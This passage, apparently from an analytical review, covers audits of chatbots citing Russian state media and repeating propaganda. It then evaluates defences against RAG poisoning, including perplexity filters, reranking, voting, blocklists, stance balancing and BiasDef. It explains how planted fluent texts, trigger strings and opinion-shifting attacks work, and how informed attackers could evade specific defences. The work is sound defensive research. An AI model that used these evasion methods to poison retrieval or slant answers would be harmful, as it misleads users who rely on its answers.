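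The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. Most of the rest were to Russian state media and institutions, which are open about their affiliation. The answers were generally factual but rarely mentioned that a source was tied to a state.

An answer that properly cites a Russian ministry for the ministry's own announcement counts towards the 34.6%, as does one that cites a propaganda article. The figure therefore measures how often answers cite state-linked sources, not how often they repeat falsehoods.

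Exposure did not rise before the vote, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues infer that the language gap came mainly from how assistants retrieve pages rather than from coordinated interference. The lack of a rise is good evidence against a campaign timed for the election, but not against one that ran at a steady rate for years. Their comparison with Sweden's 2026 election is more informative. Russian-language answers there cited hostile-state sources 20.9% of the time, which suggests that much of the effect follows the language across countries. They attribute Latvia's higher figure partly to its Russian-language media environment, which reflects Russia's long-standing efforts to influence Russian speakers abroad. If this explanation is right, the Russian state affected the answers largely through media it had built for human audiences.

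In an October 2025 audit, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, Italian, German and French. Almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. According to ISD's *Talking Points*, the language of the question had limited impact, with such sources appearing in 12 of 60 results for Spanish and Italian and in 9 of 60 for German and French. ISD did not test Russian, the language in which the NATO centre found the large effect, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

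Wording and subject mattered more in ISD's results. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that neutral questions led to Russian sources in 11% of cases, biased questions in 18% and openly manipulative ones in 24%. Questions about Ukrainian conscription and perceptions of NATO led to Russian sources 28.5% of the time, compared with 10% or less for questions about war crimes and refugees.

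Small audits can produce alarming headlines. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) asked five chatbots four questions each and found that four of the chatbots referred to Russian-funded channels or sites with Kremlin narratives. One such reference was enough for a chatbot to be counted.

In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders directly asked chatbots for material from RT and Sputnik, which the EU has sanctioned. Only Meta AI refused throughout, while Gemini and Mistral's Vibe gave way after repeated requests, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). The test shows that most of these products don't enforce the sanctions, but it doesn't measure how often people see the material without asking for it.

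### What the assistants repeat

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, October 2026) reports the highest rate of assistants repeating contested or false claims. The auditors built their questions from claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its 128 answers about contested or false claims, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128.

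Many of those answers were cautious. One question was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to the Index, it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation. One of Mistral's answers was a plain yes. Both answers count as repetition, although only Mistral's would mislead a careful reader.

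Of the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral's presented it as true 48% of the time and Claude's 28%. Multiplying these rates by how often each assistant repeated a claim gives the share of all answers that presented one as true, about 34% for Mistral and 20% for Claude. These shares are still high, and the questions were selected because reliable coverage was missing.

Mistral's answers about Volnoye also varied over eight attempts, from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as settled fact, so an auditor who asked once could have recorded either. If the auditors asked every question eight times, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions, so a few unusual claims could shift the percentages considerably.

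The Global Disinformation Index's audit examined what two models do with claims already present on Kremlin-aligned sites. In its announcement, the organization says the analysis shows that entities linked to the Russian state regularly use language models to amplify propaganda. The audit can't establish this because it didn't measure how often anyone published a claim in order to reach a model, or how often people ask about such claims.

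The British think tank Demos tested five models with questions about narratives published by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned organisation founded by the Wagner Group's late leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). The researchers took all 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles, including a claim that Ukraine puts dead soldiers' bodies into meat products. They wrote the questions in English, French and German and collected about 3,000 answers.

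About 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claim in some way. Another 16.6% endorsed it or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. The remaining 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. The failure rate is therefore 16.6%, or 47.5% if the third group is counted as failures.

The tested models differed somewhat from the products most people use. OpenAI replied that the model tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, had been available only through its developer API and had since been retired. Mistral also distinguished the raw model in the study from its consumer assistant.

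*Haversack of RAG*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that the Demos design can't distinguish retrieved propaganda from propaganda the models remembered from training. This objection is weaker for answers that cited one of the Foundation's articles than for answers with no link. The post also disputes the evidence of deliberate targeting. The Foundation's web pages have a setting that lets search engines show text excerpts of any length, and Demos treated this as a strong sign that the pages were aimed at AI systems. If, as the post says, a standard WordPress plug-in adds the setting automatically and Demos's own release page contains it, the setting is not evidence of intent.

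The American broadcaster NPR put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. NewsGuard's researchers wrote the questions, basing them on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

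Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that chatbots failed to challenge the narrative in 12 of 180 answers (6.7%), while search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%). The search engines did worse even though they were judged by a different, lenient rule. A results page failed only if its relevant links offered nothing but false information, so a page with one correction among several false reports would pass.

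The test produced 62 AI summaries. Google's appeared for all but three questions and were mostly correct, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. The finding that AI summaries did worse therefore applies more to some products than to others. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the responses scored as failures still gave useful context.

CivilNet's test in Armenia shows how one topic can determine the result of a small audit. Hovhannisyan and colleagues took seven false narratives from before the country's June 2026 election and worded each as a neutral question, a leading question and an instruction to play a role, such as that of a pro-Russian analyst. They gave each version to the free editions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude in Armenian, Russian and English, twice in each language, and collected 504 answers.

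Chatbots produced direct propaganda in response to 7.2% of neutral questions, 4.2% of leading questions and 53.3% of role-play instructions. Telling a chatbot to argue a pro-Russian case is a request for propaganda, so the last figure measures how often deliberate misuse succeeds rather than how often ordinary users are exposed to propaganda.

Eleven of the 12 bad answers to neutral questions concerned one narrative, that famous foreign artists had criticised Armenia's prime minister. The other six narratives together produced one bad answer out of about 144. Some of the 11 may have been partly ordinary hallucination. Gemini named a musician and an actress as critics, but CivilNet could find no such statements by either, and Gemini could have produced those names without anyone planting them.

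### Why the figures differ

The audits look more alike once the comparison is limited to answers that accept a claim or leave it unchallenged.

| Audit | Questions | What counts | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 Kremlin claims, from well known to obscure | Supports the claim | 5% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots | 30 false narratives from three countries | Fails to challenge the narrative | 6.7% |
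| Hovhannisyan and colleagues | Seven Armenian narratives, neutral wording | Direct propaganda | 7.2% |
| Demos | 50 narratives from one sanctioned organisation | Endorses the claim or treats it as legitimate debate | 16.6% |
| Global Disinformation Index, Claude | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Presents the claim as true | about 20% |
| Global Disinformation Index, Mistral | The same | The same | about 34% |

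The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the remaining spread, since the highest rates come from claims that auditors selected for their lack of coverage. The models also differ, so the table can't isolate the effect of question choice. None of the question lists is a sample of what people ask, so the percentages can't be converted into a share of all conversations.

Auditors could also rank the same chatbot best or worst depending on whether they count the propaganda sources it cites or the false claims it supports. In the re-test by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini cited no Pravda sites but supported the most false claims, while Copilot cited Pravda often and seldom supported a false claim. Re:Baltica, which looked at sources, rated Gemini the cleanest of the five chatbots it tested. CivilNet, which looked at content, found the most propaganda in Gemini's answers, at 36%.

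The same distinction may explain why ISD's audit found more Russian sources in answers to biased questions, while CivilNet's found slightly less propaganda in answers to leading ones. A chatbot that recognises a false premise may look up the claim and cite its source to reject it. However, CivilNet's difference is about five answers, so it could easily be due to chance.

Results also depend on how answers are coded. Alyukov and colleagues sorted answers by hand according to whether they supported a claim. About ten answers cited Pravda and presented its claims as part of a picture of "conflicting reports", and these were coded as not supporting the claim. Under a rule like that of Demos, they might have counted as treating propaganda as legitimate debate, which would have raised the rate from 5% to about 7%. CivilNet had two language models score each answer before its staff reviewed the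 results. This makes a large audit feasible, but reviewers who see a score first may be inclined to accept it.

### Data voids and well-documented topics

Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda citations only where reliable coverage was thin, but Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found hostile-state sources most often on well-documented topics. If data voids were the whole explanation, those sources should have appeared most often on poorly documented topics.

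The two teams were mostly counting different publishers. An obscure Pravda page may reach the top few results only when almost no other pages cover its subject, as with the invented subjects in the publication tests. A large state news agency has a long archive and covers the same events as other outlets, so a search can return its articles even when many others are available.

Language probably matters too. The re-test used only English questions, whereas the NATO centre's highest figure was for Russian. A topic can have plenty of independent coverage in Latvian and English but much less in Russian, which would leave a void for Russian speakers even if the topic looks well documented overall. To check this, researchers would have to count the independent pages on each topic in each language.

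On a well-documented topic, an assistant can cite a state outlet and still get the facts right from the surrounding sources. This fits the NATO centre's finding that the answers were generally factual. In a data void, the false report may be the only source available. Data voids are therefore a better explanation for assistants repeating falsehoods than for their citing state media. Factual answers can still be one-sided, and counting citations does not measure that.

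The evidence on voids is limited. Alyukov and colleagues had only three questions about widely covered claims to compare with those about obscure ones, and the Global Disinformation Index had no comparison group because it chose only voids. Abu-Fadel describes a study by Morgan Wack and colleagues in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. The fact-checks may have caused the difference, but so may coverage by other outlets, since fact-checkers may choose prominent claims that those outlets have covered.

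The Global Disinformation Index blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches and compared 34 matched pairs of answers, with and without the blocklist. Blocked sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the blocklist and one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 without it and 13 with it. With so few answers, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. The claims could also have reached Claude through sites not on the list.

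## Tests of defences

An operator can defend a system by rewording the question before the search, removing or reordering passages after it, or changing the generator's instructions. The attacks a defence can stop depend mainly on the property it checks. For example, a filter for garbled wording can miss false passages that are well written, and a fact check can miss true passages that together present only one side.

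| Measure | What it checks or changes | Against a planted falsehood | Against true but one-sided documents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | How predictable the wording is | Only if the text is garbled | Only if the text is garbled | Discards some honest text |
| Rewording and reranking | The match between question and passage | Partly | Partly | Extra computing |
| Separate answers, then a vote | Agreement among documents | Yes, if honest documents that give the answer outnumber planted ones | No, and may add to the slant | One generation per document |
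| Clustering and consistency checks | Documents that differ from the rest or from the model's memory | Sometimes | Rarely | Extra computing and model calls |
| Attention-based filter | Words that draw unusual attention inside the model | Only if the text contains a trigger | No | Access to the model's internals |
| Sceptical or neutral prompt | How the generator weighs its evidence | Sometimes | A little | Almost none |
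| Blocking user-written sites | Where a page is published | Yes, on the blocked sites | Yes, on the blocked sites | Loses first-hand accounts |
| Stance balancing and BiasDef | The positions that passages take | Not designed for it | Yes | Can distort lopsided evidence |

### Odd wording

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | the tokens before wᵢ)).

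A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Some attacks build strings token by token so that a retriever ranks them highly. These strings tend to have high perplexity, so a filter can discard passages above a threshold.

Fluent attacks easily pass perplexity filters. Hu and colleagues report a perplexity of about 13 for Confundo's planted texts and 23 for the Harry Potter dataset they targeted, so the planted text was more predictable than the genuine text. Evading the filter did not make the attack less effective. When Confundo was trained without its fluency reward, perplexity rose to 64 and the success rate fell from 88% to between 72% and 77%.

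Gong and colleagues compared four attacks and found that perplexity clearly separated only Unic-RAG, which plants commands and unnatural trigger strings, from clean documents. The scores for PoisonedRAG, Topic-FlipRAG and DiscourseFlip largely overlapped with those of clean documents.

Zhang and colleagues compared 300 forum snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones of the same length. A planted snippet was more fluent than a randomly chosen ordinary one about two times in three, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would mostly discard ordinary ones. Removing low-perplexity text instead would penalise people who write well, and would not be much better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

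*RAGSentinel* (2026) states the general problem: a defence that uses only the surface of the text relies on exactly what the attacker controls.

### Rewording and reranking

If a planted text closely matches one wording of a question, rewording the question before the search may stop the retriever from finding it. Hu and colleagues tried this against Confundo with Llama3-8b as the generator, and the attack's success rate fell from 88% to 81%. Rewording the retrieved passages instead lowered it to 76%, and doing both lowered it to 73%. With Qwen3-8b, which is from the same family as the model that wrote the planted texts, the rate fell only to 83%.

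Paraphrasing questions also weakened the opinion attacks without stopping them. In Gong and colleagues' tests, it reduced the average stance shift by 37% for Topic-FlipRAG and 23% for DiscourseFlip, which depends less on any one wording. In random masking, the system hides some of the words, computes embeddings for several masked copies and averages the results. Topic-FlipRAG stayed effective when fewer than 30% of the words were masked. Heavier masking weakened the attack but also made ordinary retrieval worse.

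A reranker is a second model that reorders the retrieved passages. Reranking barely helped against Confundo, which still succeeded 78% of the time, because the order of the passages had little influence on the answer. Reranking can do more when it chooses from a larger pool, because it can then keep a planted passage out of the prompt. GRADA, a method of this kind, links documents that resemble one another and lowers the rank of those that match the question but have few links to the rest. With GRADA, the share of questions for which DiscourseFlip got a document retrieved fell from 63% to 41%, and the average stance shift fell by 28%, so most of the effect remained.

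Gong and colleagues also had a model rewrite every retrieved passage in neutral language. This almost eliminated the effect of Unic-RAG because it removed the attack's commands, but it had only a limited effect on attacks that relied on evidence. Neutral rewriting does not add missing information, so a passage about the savings on bus fuel would still omit childcare.

Hu and colleagues tested these defences only against attacks that aim for a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. They did not test them against Confundo's hallucination attack, which might be easier to stop because a reranker could reject a passage unrelated to the question.

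### Voting and consistency

RobustRAG has the generator answer from each retrieved document separately and then combines the answers. Yang and colleagues say this keeps one document from affecting how the model reads another and can guarantee robustness. If four Alder Valley documents give August 2023 and a planted one gives August 2019, the false date loses by four votes to one.

A vote among answers generated separately from each retrieved document fails if most of those documents are planted, as they were in the original PoisonedRAG experiment, or if no genuine document contains the answer. It also requires one generation per document, so computation grows with each document added.

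A majority vote may do harm on contested questions. Suppose three documents favour the four-day week and two oppose it. An ordinary answer might mention both sides, whereas a majority vote returns "yes". Gong and colleagues did not test RobustRAG because they argue that voting amplifies polarisation. This is plausible, but without a test they can't show how large the effect would be.

In *RAGuard* (2026), the model answers once from all the documents and then again with each document left out in turn, which shows how much the answer depends on any single document. With five documents, this takes six generations. One influential document should stand out, but if several planted documents repeat the same claim, removing one may not change the answer.

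The developers limit their claims to factual questions and name PoisonedRAG and FlippedRAG as attacks they still need to test. Their planted texts had almost no effect on a retriever that counts words, even without a defence, so these texts may have been easier to stop than the attacks in the earlier sections.

TrustRAG first groups the retrieved documents by meaning and looks for any outside the main groups. It then examines suspicious documents further and tries to resolve conflicts between the documents and the model's own knowledge. The second step can help only with facts the model has learned, so it offers little protection for the date in Alder Valley.

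### Attention and instructions

Some filters examine the generator's attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each word influences the processing of the others. A trigger string can attract an abnormal share of attention, which these filters detect. Wu and Saxena argue that the filters would miss ordinary one-sided prose because it contains no such trigger, but they base this on how the filters work and did not run one. The filters also require access to the model's internals, which companies using a model through an API usually lack.

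A sceptical prompt takes far fewer resources. It helped some models reject false text in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, but they also had to answer from memory, which a RAG system usually can't rely on. Wu and Saxena told the model to think critically in every run on contested questions, and its answers still showed the planted bias. They did not run the same test without the instruction, so the instruction may have reduced the bias somewhat.

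Gong and colleagues tested a narrower instruction that told the model to stay neutral on one protected topic. With this instruction in place, DiscourseFlip kept about 60% of its coverage (the share of questions whose answers it moved) and 45% of its average stance shift. They reasonably conclude that the safeguard is insufficient, although it removed more than half of the shift. The safeguard's main weakness is that the operator has to know in advance which topics, including related ones, need protection.

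### Blocking and screening sources

Blocking sites where anyone can post prevents the attack Zhang and colleagues studied, whatever the planted text contains, because the agent never receives pages from those sites. They blocked eight such domains for Co-STORM, one of their deep-research agents, and repeated all 176 questions.

The agent did not search further to replace what it had lost. It retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports contained 12.9 citations instead of 14.9. Its average quality rating from an automatic judge fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

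Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that blocking degrades the reports, but these losses are very small. They suggest that the ratings mostly reflect how well the model writes and don't capture the value of first-hand accounts. They may be right, since someone who wants to know how hard it is to cancel a subscription could learn more from a forum than from the company's website. Researchers could test this by asking people with such questions to compare the two sets of reports.

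A blocklist also misses false pages on sites it does not list. Germain published his hot-dog ranking on his own website, and Liu and colleagues bought placements on publishing platforms that a short blocklist could easily omit.

A less drastic option is to have a language model inspect each snippet. Zhang and colleagues calculated that checking only user-written pages would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, while checking every page would increase it by 33% to 61%. They did not measure how many planted passages the model would catch or how many honest recommendations it would discard.

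They also tested whether similarity scores could expose a poisoned report. Each poisoned report was very similar to the clean report on the same question, and more similar than two clean reports on different questions within the same subject were to each other. This comparison favours the attack, since answers to different questions naturally differ more. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been fairer. Even so, inserting one product changes so little of a long report that overall similarity is unlikely to reveal it, and an operator would not normally have a clean copy for comparison.

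### Why true documents get through

A fact-checker judges one claim at a time, so it can't detect a slant that comes from the selection of true claims.

Outlier detection usually compares documents by subject and wording. A page arguing for the four-day week closely resembles one arguing against it, because both discuss the same district, teachers and timetable. The planted documents in Yang and colleagues' experiment did not stand out as copies of each other either, since none of the 588 was a near-duplicate of another, while six of the 1,478 human-written ones were. When planted documents fill most of the results, an outlier filter may remove the one remaining document that disagrees with them, because it is the unusual one.

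Choosing documents that differ from one another seems more promising. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a standard method, picks them one by one. At each step it takes the document d with the highest value of

λ Sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) max Sim(d, dⱼ),

where q is the question, dⱼ ranges over the documents already chosen and λ sets the balance between relevance and variety. But two pages can differ in content and still take the same side. One might support the four-day week because of fuel costs and the other because of recruitment.

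Yang and colleagues tested MMR at their highest dose. With opposing documents planted, MMR improved the stance score from −0.325 to −0.148, which is still a clear lean. Wu and Saxena found that MMR also discards useful evidence. Under their attack, the share of relevant genuine passages among the results was 47% to 65% lower than in an unattacked system with no defence.

### Two documents for, two against, one neutral

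Yang and colleagues' own defence controls the mix of positions in the documents given to the generator. A classifier with 355 million parameters labels the top 20 retrieved documents as supporting, opposing or neutral. The system then fills the generator's five places with the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If one kind is missing, it searches down to rank 50, and if it still can't meet the quota, it fills the remaining places by rank. The system also adds a short note to the prompt saying that the documents may be unbalanced, with an instruction to weigh the best evidence on each side.

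The table gives the stance scores with Claude Opus 4.8 at the two highest doses. Without any poisoning or defence, the score was +0.043.

| Planted documents per topic | No defence | Prompt only | Balancing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 supporting | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| 7 supporting | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| 5 opposing | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
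| 7 opposing | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Most of the defence's effect came from balancing, even though it left most of the planted text in place. With seven supporting documents per topic, the average number of planted documents in the prompt fell only from 1.74 to 1.18. MMR let through slightly fewer, 1.05, but the answers leaned at least as much. The defence evidently worked by ensuring that the prompt included the other side.

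Balancing alone left a lean of +0.153 in that test. Classification errors do not explain this lean, since the score was +0.137 on questions where all five labels were correct. The planted documents may have argued more forcefully than the genuine ones. That would fit the effect of the added prompt, which tells the model not to be swayed by emphasis and brought the score close to zero.

The defence also worked with four other generators. With seven supporting documents planted, their scores ranged from +0.318 to +0.495 without the defence and from +0.045 to +0.063 with it. With the fewest documents planted, there was less lean to correct, and the improvement could be due to chance.

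The defence also adds little delay. Labelling 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time Claude took to write an answer, and just under a second on an ordinary processor. Without an attack, ratings for source support and accuracy fell by less than 0.04 on a five-point scale, and the answers covered more of the relevant arguments.

The classifier labelled about 90% of the planted documents correctly, but its mistakes can defeat the quota. For example, it mislabelled two planted documents on electronic voting machines, which then filled both places meant for the opposing side. The number of planted documents in the prompt rose from three to four.

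### BiasDef

Wu and Saxena designed BiasDef to remove planted passages instead of balancing what remains. The retriever first collects 20 candidates. For each one, BiasDef records its similarity to the question, x, and its polarization score, y. It then tries every possible cut-off t for similarity and compares the polarization scores on either side, choosing the cut-off that maximises

KL(q_L ‖ q_R) = Σ q_L(y) log(q_L(y) / q_R(y)),

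where q_L is the distribution of scores among the less similar passages and q_R the distribution among the more similar ones. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the two distributions become more different. BiasDef discards every passage above the cut-off and passes on the five most relevant of the rest.

Suppose the three passages closest to a question about the four-day week have similarities of about 0.9 and polarization scores near +0.7, while the others have similarities below 0.7 and scores scattered around zero. The best cut-off falls between the two groups, so the defence removes the first three passages. Wu and Saxena prove that the cut-off separates planted from genuine passages perfectly if every planted passage is more similar to the question than every genuine one.

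With BiasDef in place, a single planted passage still reached the top five results for about one question in five. When the attacker planted five or ten passages, they took up about a fifth of the top five places, down from more than 90% without a defence. BiasDef removed every planted passage for over 70% of questions.

BiasDef reduced the bias in answers to the Wikipedia questions by a factor of 5.1 for Llama-3, 6.3 for the DeepSeek model and 8.6 for GPT-4.1. The factor was 4.9 on questions adapted from HotpotQA and 2.5 on Reddit discussions. Between 12% and 40% of the bias therefore remained, as measured by the same kind of score that BiasDef uses to filter.

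BiasDef took an average of 465 milliseconds per question. It also lost relevant evidence when there was no attack, reducing the share of relevant passages in the results from 0.64 to 0.56. This happened because the procedure always picks a cut-off and discards the passages above it, which are the ones most similar to the question.

### False balance

A fixed quota is appropriate only if both sides deserve equal space. Suppose someone asks whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents, and the top 50 documents include 45 that support its safety, three neutral ones and two that dispute it. Under the quota, the model would receive two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one. The opposing view would make up 4% of the retrieved documents but 40% of those given to the model.

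The quota could also help an attacker. Because the system searches for opposing pages, the two only have to be among the first 50 results to reach the prompt, rather than outrank dozens of others.

Yang and colleagues do not discuss this objection, but they restrict the method to questions that have no single accepted answer and on which evidence supports several positions. Under the added prompt, the model should also give a balanced answer only if the question is genuinely contested, which leaves it some room to say that the evidence favours one side. The restriction is sensible, but the system has no step that decides which questions qualify, so somebody has to decide. Misjudging a question about vaccines could be worse than the slant the defence was meant to correct. Gong and colleagues' neutrality instruction has the same problem.

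Wu and Saxena have a better reply in principle, because they measure bias against the answer the system gave before the attack. By that standard, a defence should restore the earlier answer, even if that answer firmly supported the vaccine.

In practice, BiasDef has no access to the earlier answer. If the most relevant genuine pages all support the vaccine while less relevant ones vary, the cut-off could remove the best evidence. Wu and Saxena say that attacks are harder on questions with a strong factual consensus, because an attacker can find few accurate passages that depart from it. Yet they list vaccine safety among the "genuinely contested" questions, and accurate reports of possible side effects can still mislead readers about the risk.

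### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these experiments tested a defence against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. An attacker who knows how a defence works may be able to avoid it, so success against an older attack is weak evidence of lasting protection. The testers also have a stake in the results, because they want the attack or defence they invented to succeed.

In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) did test their defence against an attacker who knew its design. The defence combines clustering, a filter for the typical two-part structure of planted texts, and a consistency check by a language model. The attacker reworded the part of each text that the filter was meant to catch. On Natural Questions, this attack succeeded 32% of the time without the consistency check and 15% with it.

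The check also raised accuracy by 18 points when there was no attack, but it added 16 to 19 seconds per question, about three times as long as Claude took to write an answer in Yang and colleagues' tests. The result covers only factual errors, and an attacker who also tried to fool the consistency check might do better.

Yang and colleagues did not test stance balancing in this way. To make the classifier mislabel a document, an attacker could support a proposal by condemning the alternative. This happened by accident in their voting-machine example, and a deliberate attempt might succeed much more often.

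Wu and Saxena argue that an informed attacker must choose between extreme, highly relevant passages, which BiasDef can easily separate from genuine ones, and milder passages, which affect the answer less. Avoiding this trade-off would require precise knowledge of the genuine passages, which their attacker lacks. An attacker may lack that knowledge when the passages come from a private archive, but on the open web anyone can read the competing pages.

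An attacker could also keep the extreme position but make the passages slightly less similar to the question, so that they mix with genuine ones on either side of the cut-off. Wu and Saxena's analysis shows that errors increase with this kind of overlap, and they note that less polished passages are harder to filter. Some of the less relevant passages would no longer be retrieved, and only an experiment could show whether the attacker would still benefit overall.
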